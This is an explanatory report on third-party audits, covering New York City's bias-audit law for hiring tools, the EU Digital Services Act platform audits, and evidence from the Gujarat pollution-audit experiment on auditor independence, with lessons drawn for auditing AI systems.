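About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

Wright and colleagues describe the other 95% of employers as being in "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, because only the employer knows whether the law applies. Some of those employers may not use such tools, may have decided that their tools fall outside the definition, or may never have heard of the law. Others may have commissioned an audit and withheld it, posted it where the students did not look, or still have been searching for an auditor. Some may also have emailed their notices to applicants.

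They also say that a published audit with a ratio of 0.6 could help somebody sue the employer for discrimination, which might cost far more than a fine under Local Law 144. A lawyer might reasonably advise the employer to give the software's score slightly less weight, so that the software no longer needs an audit, or to publish nothing and take the small risk of a fine.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, spending hundreds of hours over about 18 months, and still found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. An industry report found that more than 98% of these companies use software to track job applications. The law would not cover much of that software, and not every company hires in New York, so these figures don't show how many companies broke the law. But given the gap between them, the published audits are unlikely to cover most of the automated screening in the city.

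In *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem from the auditors' perspective. They sent 42 invitations and interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. They also examined the 46 comments from the last round of consultation on the rule, in which the law's scope was a main point of disagreement.

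Some members of the team belonged to organisations that had submitted comments, and several auditors with published reports declined to take part. The interviews took place in the law's first six months, when people were still learning how it worked. But the department's own record supports the claim about scope, because the department states there that it changed the definition after the first consultation to "ensure greater focus".

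### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports by 11 auditors, covering 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. The lead author works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team has published its data and code for others to check.

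In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding that 96% of the 386 ratios in their smaller collection exceeded 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios. If 4% of ratios were low and were scattered at random, about 60% of audits with all 23 ratios would have at least one. Some of the low ratios are probably due to chance in small samples, but readers often cannot tell which from the published tables alone.

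The data behind the ratios were often poor. In 83% of the audits, information on race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for more than half. The rule requires real data from past applicants but allows "test data" if there is too little for a statistically significant audit. The department left auditors to decide what counts as statistically significant and set no requirements for test data, hoping that good practice would develop.

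The law did not always lead to good auditing practice. Sixteen percent of the reports used test data. One auditor had used a random number generator to invent the applicants' scores. Even a tool that discriminates would look fair on random scores, because the scores did not come from the tool. In another report, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

Real data can mislead too, because the rule allows an auditor to pool the records of several employers. Suppose a large employer has 900 male and 900 female applicants, and half of each group advances. A small employer using the same software has 100 of each, and 50 men and 25 women advance. The small employer's own ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.50, but the pooled ratio is 0.95, and it may publish the pooled figure if it gave the auditor its data. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much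 of an employer's own data was in the audit on its website. Reports on HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share results from the same analyses.

These audits did not support some companies' claims about them. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor marked tools as having "passed" various tests, even when demographic data were missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. Job seekers could easily mistake such statements for certificates, which the law does not provide for.

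Despite these faults, the reports have been useful. Before the law, outsiders rarely saw how often a commercial hiring tool selected people of different races. Now they can compare dozens of tables and ask an employer why one group does much worse than another. The reports also let state officials test how well the city was enforcing its law.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes the review in detail. Both work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, so the firm would benefit if employers feared enforcement more. Their account agrees closely with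 those of two law firms.

The department had examined 32 companies that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had identified as publishing audits, and found one problem. The state auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies posted the results. Nobody has proved these violations, and some companies may account for more than one.

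All 32 companies had at least published something, so the comparison shows only how the city checked employers that were visibly trying to comply, not those that had ignored the law. It also suggests that a lack of technical knowledge was not the main obstacle, since anyone with a checklist can see that a required number is missing from a web page. According to DLA Piper, the department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews but did not use it. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, add that the department made little use of the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

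The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two about these tools during the period, the news site Hoodline (2026) reported. State auditors tested the complaint process by calling the city's 311 helpline. Three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department, and one operator told the caller to complain to the employer.

A better helpline would have solved only part of the problem. The department's official answers ask people to include the tool's name and type in their complaint, but the law does not require the notice to applicants to give either. Applicants who receive a notice may therefore not know these details, and those who receive no notice may not know that the employer used a tool at all. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but two complaints are hardly evidence of compliance when most victims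 would not know they had grounds to complain.

Sources disagree about what else the department could have done. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative, while Timko and Schmidt report that proactive enforcement is allowed but rare. The law lets the city bring court proceedings and does not require a complaint first. Either way, the department needed no special powers to read public websites and write to large employers that had posted no audit, asking whether they used such a tool.

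### What changed in 2026

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and records, regular checks that employers renew their audits every year, and more help from the city's technology office. It also agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools.

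It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the state auditors had found. It said it relies on complaints because its resources are limited. These refusals matter more than most of the promises, because checking annual renewals won't catch an employer that never published an audit.

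The department now has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, describes his first ten months. The mayor has given the department more money and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. If he means to include Local Law 144, he could reverse the earlier refusals without new legislation.

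The audit requirements seem not to have changed. In August 2026 the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the official web page on the law, still linked to the original law, the rule and the questions and answers, and mentioned no amendment. According to the page, people could report an employer for failing to obtain an audit, publish a summary or send a notice. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and report on how algorithmic tools affect employees, and its title mentions no other measures. Council members have also proposed a city office to handle complaints about unlawful uses of AI, according to Hoodline.

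Connecticut's legislature borrowed the notices from New York's law but left out the bias audits when it wrote its own law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027. Instead, courts and the state's human rights commission may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, as Cunningham and Witt explain. This gives employers some reason to test, whereas employers in New York may fear that a published result will be used against them. But Connecticut employers can keep bad results private, so the public will probably see even fewer figures than in New York.

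### Which part of the law failed

The law achieved little, but not because it lacked a precise measure. The formula for the impact ratio came from established federal practice, and the city published it, with worked tables, before enforcement began. Anyone who thinks binding rules should wait for agreed technical standards has to explain why such an exact metric didn't make this law more effective.

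The metric had faults. The median can hide what happens to the best-scoring applicants, and the ratio ignores people whose sex or race is unknown. Auditors also applied the formula inconsistently. No ratio should exceed 1, because each group is compared with the group selected at the highest rate, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison. Better guidance could have fixed this, as could a regulator that read the reports and returned the faulty ones.

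Groves and colleagues put more blame on the decision to require publication without any minimum ratio. The law's supporters hoped that job seekers would avoid employers with biased tools, and that employers and vendors would then improve the tools. For this to work, applicants would have to find the audit, understand it and have other work to choose from. They would also have to guess whether a human reviewer would treat them any better, since no law requires employers to publish the same figures for human reviewers.

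Requiring a minimum impact ratio of 0.8 would have created a consequence for bad results. But employers could have met the requirement by pooling their data with a better employer's or by choosing favorable test data, and results for small groups would have depended largely on chance. The requirement would have been worth adding only after the city had tightened its rules on audit data.

Access to data was a more basic problem. The vendor usually holds the records, but the law makes the employer responsible for the audit, partly because many vendors are outside the city's jurisdiction. The auditors in Groves and colleagues' study had great difficulty getting data from both vendors and employers, even though calculating an impact ratio requires only a list of applicants with their sex, race and result, not access to the software's code.

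The city did not need power over vendors to obtain those lists. The law already forbids employers from using a tool without an audit, so an employer could refuse to buy from any vendor that withheld the data. Weak enforcement and a narrow definition made the access problem worse, because few employers will insist on the data if they expect no penalty for skipping the audit, or if they can avoid the law by changing the weight they give to a score.

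Those two faults probably weakened the law most. Even if the law had used a perfect metric and provided full access to vendors' records, an employer could still have declared itself exempt, and the department would not have asked why. The definition is harder to fix because city officials cannot see how much weight a manager gives to a score. Requiring every employer that buys screening software to register it with the city, whether or not the employer thinks the law applies, would at least have shown officials where to look. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits. This would help readers find audits and prevent employers from quietly replacing old results, but it would not reveal which employers had never commissioned an audit.

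### Whether discrimination fell

Nobody can tell from the published audits whether discrimination has fallen. If the average ratio rose from 0.85 one year to 0.90 the next, the tools might have become fairer, or the employers with the worst results might have stopped publishing. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some successors appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier report, and without a version number it was difficult to know whether the tool had changed.

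Even a reliable series of ratios would describe only one step in hiring. An employer could adopt a fairer screening tool and then reject the same people at interview. It could also avoid the audit by dropping the tool and going back to human screeners, who might discriminate more or less. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot know whether the law is reducing employment discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor.

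A better test would measure how employers treat applicants, as economists have done by sending out equivalent résumés under different names. Researchers would need results from before and after the law took effect, both in New York and in similar cities without such a law. The earlier results for New York exist only if somebody ran a suitable experiment before July 2023. Researchers can still collect earlier results in Connecticut until October 2027.

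## What have Europe's yearly audits of large online platforms found?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates the large online platforms that need a yearly outside audit under the Digital Services Act (DSA), whereas New York's employers can decide for themselves whether the audit law there covers them. Almost all of the designated platforms have published their audits, and in each of the first two rounds more than four in five reports were negative overall. Many of the failures concern late notices and incomplete reports. Auditors have concluded much less about whether the platforms' algorithms cause harm, and they usually avoid assessing any duty that the Commission is already investigating.

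### The rules for auditors and platforms

The audit duty applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including social networks, marketplaces and pornography sites. *Explaining VLOP* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox have crossed that threshold.

The European Commission set out the detailed rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which it adopted in October 2023, about two months after the first audited period began. The company chooses and pays its auditor, as Google (2025) notes in its reply to its own audit. Before the audit starts, the company must explain its internal controls, its algorithms and the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. It must then give the auditor access to all the necessary data and to its staff, premises, computer systems and test environments. New York's auditors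 have no comparable right, and they struggled to obtain lists of job applicants.

The auditor must reach a "reasonable" level of assurance, which the regulation defines as "high but not absolute". For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. "Positive with comments" means the platform passed, but the auditor suggested improvements or commented on the company's benchmarks. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that meets 59 of 60 duties gets the same overall result as one that meets none.

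A company whose audit report is not positive has one month to respond to the auditor's recommendations. It may reject a recommendation if it explains why and describes any alternative measures it has taken, according to the text of the law in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

### How an auditor checked YouTube's recommender system

A recommender system chooses which videos or posts each user sees. Article 34 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including risks to children, fundamental rights and public debate. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. The European Commission tells auditors to examine how the company identified each risk, how it judged likelihood and severity, and whether it tested its assumptions with the people most affected. Auditors must also assess whether the company's countermeasures are effective,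 partly by comparing the situation before and after they were introduced. But auditors have to test the algorithm itself only if they have reasonable doubts or consider a test necessary.

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) quotes several steps from the accounting firm EY's first-round audit of YouTube. EY inspected the criteria and thresholds YouTube used to score each risk, and the reasons for the scores. It read the recommender system's documentation and code, and found that the main parameters matched those YouTube had publicly disclosed. It also read YouTube's written reasoning on deliberate manipulation of the service and judged that the company had assessed this properly.

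These steps can show that YouTube followed a procedure and described its system accurately, but not how often the system recommends videos about self-harm to a 14-year-old. EY tested a separate duty, to let users influence their recommendations, more directly. It compared recommendations before and after a change of settings and concluded that the settings had an influence. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) objects that EY did not report how large the influence was.

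EY also said it gave no opinion "on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", partly because algorithms may not consistently work as intended. Holznagel replies that they should be tested for that reason, and found similar statements in audits by two other large accounting firms, KPMG and Deloitte.

KPMG was more open about a gap in its audit of TikTok, saying it could not get enough evidence about all the changes to TikTok's recommender system to tell whether users' settings had worked throughout the period. According to Solarova and colleagues, TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while YouTube received positive ones for claims that had no supporting statistics. They compared only four reports, and the confidential versions may describe more testing. Still, an audit system is seriously flawed if companies get better results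 when their auditors are less candid.

Solarova and colleagues want auditors to simulate users and record how the algorithm responds. For instance, an auditor could create pairs of accounts that behave identically, turn off personalisation in one of each pair, and measure how far their recommendations diverge. The results would depend on choices such as the accounts' ages and how long each session lasts, so auditors would have to publish those choices. But they would no longer have to rely on the platform's description of its own system, which can be wrong. In an earlier study they cite, TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything.

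### Results of the first two rounds, and the start of the third

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives the most complete count. KPMG has an interest in the subject because it audits some of the platforms.

| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion: positive | 0 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
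| Overall opinion: negative | 16 | 19 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 negative reports in 2024, apparently because it includes the two without an overall opinion.

The fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% probably reflects some progress, but the percentages leave out every duty on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If one year's auditor fails a platform on a duty and the next year's auditor declines to judge it, the figures improve even though the platform may have changed nothing. This happened with at least two of X's duties.

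In 2025, platforms most often failed the duty to tell people promptly about their decisions on reported content and how to challenge them. Auditors' conclusions on this duty were negative in 43% of cases, up from 15% a year earlier. About a quarter of conclusions were negative on several related duties, such as telling users the outcome of a complaint and giving priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations officially recognised for reporting illegal content.

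By contrast, only 5% of conclusions were negative on the basic duty to assess systemic risks, and 9% on the duty to reduce them. Nearly half were "positive with comments". There were no negative conclusions on the duties specific to recommender systems, such as explaining their main parameters. Auditors can count late notices but have no agreed measure of an adequate risk assessment, so these lower rates are not evidence that platforms are better at controlling their algorithms than at sending notices.

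Comparisons between platforms are also unreliable. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in 2024, but in 2025 it had the highest share of them. Stripchat, a pornography site, received the only fully positive opinion that year. In both 2025 reports, the auditor graded whole articles of the law. KPMG then applied each grade to every duty in the article, so a single fault can count as several negative conclusions.

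*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) notes that some companies had not published their third-round documents by 1 December 2026, so a full count is not yet possible. In one available result, Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that verification would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. FTI was willing to judge the substance of a safety measure, but its first negative conclusion had not persuaded Pornhub to change its policy.

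### Why auditors decline to conclude

In the first round, EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG reached none on six for TikTok. Both lists included the assessment and reduction of systemic risks and the protection of minors. EY explained that the Commission was investigating the companies and might therefore have important contrary evidence that EY had not seen. The European Contact Group, an association of large audit firms, recommends that auditors reach no conclusion in such cases. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) suggests that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

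EY's explanation is weak. EY wrote that Facebook's owner, Meta, had cooperated fully, so EY could have reported its findings and said that the Commission might know more. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that lets auditors skip a duty because of an investigation, and he argues that an investigation should prompt closer testing.

FTI's 2024 audit of X, formerly Twitter, shows that an auditor can reach conclusions while an investigation is under way. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not provide it. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves some borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for counting this policy only as a safeguard, without considering whether leaving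 the posts up also created risks.

X refused to carry out the recommendations on systemic risk from its auditor, FTI, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. It then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. According to Albert, only X and AliExpress changed auditors of the 19 platforms audited in both rounds.

BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gives no conclusion on ten provisions under investigation. BDO gave a negative overall opinion, although it had reached no negative conclusion on any duty. EY, in the same position with Facebook and Instagram, gave no overall opinion. The Commission's rules call for a negative opinion when at least one conclusion is negative, and otherwise for an explanation of why the auditor could not decide, so EY's choice fits them better.

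For another 14 provisions, BDO examined only the design of X's procedures because X had reported no relevant cases in the ten-month period. One of these provisions was the duty to suspend people who frequently post clearly illegal content. X has tens of millions of European users, so its report of no such cases should have made the auditor suspicious.

### What the Commission found on the same platforms

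Scott (2026) reports in *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* that the Commission's fines under the DSA totalled €870 million by December 2026. The Commission has also accepted binding commitments, including one from TikTok to withdraw its Lite Rewards programme.

| Company | The Commission's action | Earlier audit results on related duties |
|---|---|---|
| X | €120 million fine in December 2025, partly for an advertising archive with missing data and barriers to access | BDO reached no conclusion on the archive for August 2024 to June 2025 |
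| AliExpress | €550 million fine in 2026 over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products | KPMG reached no conclusion on the assessment and reduction of systemic risks in 2024 |
| Temu | €200 million fine in 2026 | Temu had published no audit report by December 2025 |
| TikTok | Commitment to withdraw Lite Rewards | KPMG reached no conclusion on the assessment of systemic risks in 2024 |

The auditors neither found the faults under these duties nor cleared the companies of them. The comparison is also weak because the Commission had been investigating X since 2023, before the period that BDO audited. The fine on AliExpress concerns illegal products, and an auditor could have found problems with those under duties not in the table.

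X's handling of systemic risk would be a better test of the audits, because FTI reached negative conclusions on duties that the Commission was also investigating. But the Commission has so far fined X only once, for breaching transparency duties, so it has neither confirmed nor contradicted those conclusions.

The Commission and the auditors have also concentrated on different duties. By January 2026 the Commission had sent platforms 58 formal requests for information, most often about systemic risk, and 15 of those requests had led to investigations. Relatively few requests concerned content moderation, where auditors found the most failures. The audits could be useful for covering routine duties that the Commission has no time to check, but they have added little on the harms that worry it most.

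### Systemic risk without agreed benchmarks

Auditors often take their criteria from the company they audit. Holznagel found that EY had copied the wording of the law into its Facebook report and added Meta's own definitions where Meta had any. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook sets the threshold at seven violations in a year, and the penalty is a 24-hour geographical block. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law.

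Holznagel blames this more on the auditors than on the Commission's rules, because the DSA requires auditors to assess compliance with the law itself. He seems too generous to the rules, which require auditors to base their criteria on the company's benchmarks. According to the preamble, if a platform meets its own benchmarks but the auditor has remarks about them, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". A company with lenient benchmarks could therefore pass an audit easily.

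Some auditors have chosen their own measures where the DSA doesn't define one. For example, the DSA requires terms and conditions to be in clear and plain language but doesn't define how clear. FTI applied readability tests to X's terms and judged that an average reader aged 12 or 13 could understand them, according to X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024). Others might prefer different tests, but readers can see which ones FTI used.

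Such a test is much harder to devise for damage to public debate. BDO defends the auditors' caution by arguing that assessing systemic risk is "inherently judgmental" and that different acceptable benchmarks can produce very different results. The authorities have offered limited help. In their second yearly report on systemic risks, published in 2026, they state that the report describes platforms' practices without singling out any as "best" or "good" (quoted in datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10*).

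Campaign groups see little improvement in the platforms' own risk assessments. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive change between the first two sets in how platforms dealt with risks to elections and public debate. ECNL's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) examined three rounds and concluded that the assessments, in their current form, were unlikely to make platforms meaningfully accountable. KPMG, however, reports that platforms' risk frameworks "matured" in 2025. Both views could be right, since a company can improve its procedures and records without understanding the risks any better.

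The protection of minors is the clearest case of official guidance changing what platforms do, at least on paper. The Commission published guidelines on it in July 2025, nearly two years after the first platforms came under the audit duty. In the 2026 documents, most companies compare their child protection measures with these guidelines. Scott and Jahangir describe this as a change from the year before. Under the guidelines, a platform cannot rely on users' stated age alone. In the first audit of Facebook, EY had accepted stated age as the test of whether the company could be reasonably certain that a user was a minor.

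The Commission has always presented the audits as one of several sources of information for regulators. According to Albert, by December 2025 it had not formally addressed the auditors' refusal to judge compliance with duties under investigation. On 4 December 2026 it opened a six-week call for evidence on how well the DSA works, including the role outside groups should play in enforcement. It must complete its review by November 2027.

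## Can an auditor paid by the audited company be trusted?

X replaced its auditor, FTI, after FTI criticised its handling of systemic risk. X may have had other reasons, but the law let it choose the replacement. New York's employers and companies that want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also choose and pay the people who check them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a two-year study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, provides the best evidence on how this affects audits. Auditors chosen and paid by the factories falsely reported 29% of pollution readings as legal. When the factories could no longer choose the auditors or set their fees, and the auditors' work was checked, false reports fell by about 80%.

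### How the fee rewards leniency

Under the auditee-pays model, the audited company chooses its auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. A company that dislikes a strict report can hire a different auditor the next year, so strict auditors lose customers to lenient ones even if every auditor is honest. Auditors also compete on price, and they can undercut their rivals by doing less testing.

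Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $20,000 a year from auditing Merrow's hiring software, and Merrow would keep a lenient auditor for four more years but drop a strict one. Being strict would then cost the auditor $80,000. If a false report were discovered, the auditor would lose $2 million in damages and other business. With a 2% chance of discovery, the expected cost of leniency is $40,000, so the auditor makes more money by being lenient. With a 20% chance, the expected cost rises to $400,000, and being strict is more profitable.

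Reputation can therefore keep auditors honest when outsiders are likely to discover a false report and the auditor's customers care about it. But the auditor's customer is Merrow, not the job applicants who most need an honest audit, and Merrow may prefer a firm known for being lenient. This changes if the supermarkets that buy Merrow's software insist on an auditor they respect. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge more. They also expect large firms in concentrated markets to be more careful because these firms have more to lose, but they doubt that this is enough without supervision. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when it approved Enron's misleading accounts, and it collapsed because of the scandal that followed.

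Liability also gives an auditor a reason to be strict if rejected applicants can sue it for negligence over a false report, but a reason to be lenient if Merrow can sue it over a critical report that scares off customers. Brundage and colleagues worry that AI companies could sue auditors who acted in good faith. They also point out that auditors have far less money than AI developers and may refuse to examine the riskiest systems. They propose legal protection for auditors who follow established good practice, as long as victims still have someone to sue.

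### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat has required yearly audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. Auditors visit each plant in three seasons, measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state's pollution control board. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

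But the plants hired and paid the auditors. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed this type of audit and randomly selected 233 for new rules, while the other 240 continued as before. The new rules had four parts:

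- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

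Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 93% of readings for airborne particles were within the legal limit, and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found that 59% of readings were above the limit. This suggests that auditors invented figures that were low enough to pass but not so low as to attract attention.

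Across all pollutants, the auditors' readings at these plants were within the limit 29 percentage points more often than the colleges' were. Under the new rules, the gap was about 5 points.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings across the two and found them 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules. Because the same firms reported differently, the effect cannot be only a result of the new rules attracting more honest firms.

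Plants under the new rules then reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than the comparison group's. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

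The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. The board usually reserved its harshest penalties for them, so plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

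Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. The researchers tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300. But they had raised the money for the central fund themselves, so the experiment did not test whether industry or the state would keep paying. They also warn that the checkers might collude with the auditors if the scheme lasted longer than two years.

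### What carries over to AI

Some AI audits could copy this design closely. New York City could select one in five bias audits at random, get the list of applicants from the employer and recalculate the impact ratios. This would probably have caught the auditor that used random scores. In one respect, repeat checks are easier for AI than for factories. A plant's wastewater changes from day to day, but a company can keep a copy of the audited version of its software for someone else to run the same tests on.

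Repeat checks are much harder when the audit ends in a judgement, as with YouTube's assessment of systemic risks, because two auditors can disagree without either having been lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. A regulator could also assign auditors to some companies at random and let others choose their own. If the auditors chosen by companies were consistently milder about similar companies, the most likely explanation would be leniency.

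A company could also train its model on the questions from the first test, which would raise its score on the second test without making it any safer. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent.

Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms, but Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most capable AI models, mostly at a handful of non-profits and government institutes. A lottery among three or four qualified organisations would still prevent a company from choosing its own auditor. But drawing a new auditor every year would waste much of the time the previous one spent learning how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

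Changing who pays may also not be enough. Philanthropists already fund some AI evaluators, but developers still decide whether those evaluators can examine the next model. An evaluator who fears losing access has much the same reason to soften a report as one who fears losing a fee. In Gujarat, the law required the plants to have audits. Without a similar legal duty for AI developers to admit auditors, a central fund could be paying auditors who have no access to the models.

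### Two failures with different causes

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them to women around the world. European law required checks by a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state. PIP used the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the certifier visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010.

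The court held that the law imposed no general duty on certifiers to make surprise visits, test products or inspect business records, although they had to act on evidence of a problem. French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable, until a Paris appeal court found it negligent in 2021, 11 years after the discovery. A judgment that may come so late gives certifiers only a weak incentive to look harder.

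PIP deceived its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, and it is far from clear that the certifier was lenient to keep its fee. Random assignment might not have helped, since a different certifier could also have missed the silicone if it had announced its visits and examined only the paperwork. Surprise tests of the product would have been much more likely to detect it.

Facebook's privacy assessments had a similar weakness. As the campaign group EPIC (2018) explains, the company's 2012 settlement of a privacy case with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required an independent assessment every two years for 20 years, by an assessor whom the FTC had approved. *Audit clears Facebook despite Cambridge Analytica leaks* (Ortutay, 2018) reported that the accounting firm PwC found no problems in its assessment for February 2015 to February 2017. In the redacted copy that EPIC (2018) obtained, PwC concluded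 that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness". Yet Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained its users' data, in a leak that affected 87 million people.

The lawyer Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, blames the type of assessment that the company chose. Facebook's managers wrote statements about its privacy programme, and these became the assessment criteria. An assessor who works from such statements is unlikely to find a problem that managers have overlooked or left out. Facebook even changed the standard from one assessment to the next, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*. The assessor needed only a "reasonable basis" for its conclusions, so a written policy could often serve as evidence.

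When Facebook agreed to a $5 billion penalty, the FTC (2019) announced stricter terms for the company's assessor. The assessor would have to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and could not rely mainly on what managers said. The FTC could also remove the assessor.

Facebook chose the consultancy Protiviti, with officials' approval. In 2021 Protiviti reported that the main elements of the privacy programme were in place but that its "gaps and weaknesses" required substantial further work. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* relied heavily on these findings in 2023. It proposed barring the company, by then called Meta, from releasing new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps.

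The company chose the assessor both times, so that alone cannot explain why the second report was much more critical. The new rules on evidence probably helped, as did the FTC's power to remove the assessor. But Protiviti was also a different firm, working after a huge scandal, when missing another problem would have been embarrassing.

### What AI auditors said about their own work

*Who Audits the Auditors?* describes AI auditing in 2022, before New York's law took effect. The researchers listed 438 people at 189 organisations with some connection to the field, interviewed ten leading figures and received 152 survey responses. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit, and most lived in the United States, Britain or the EU.

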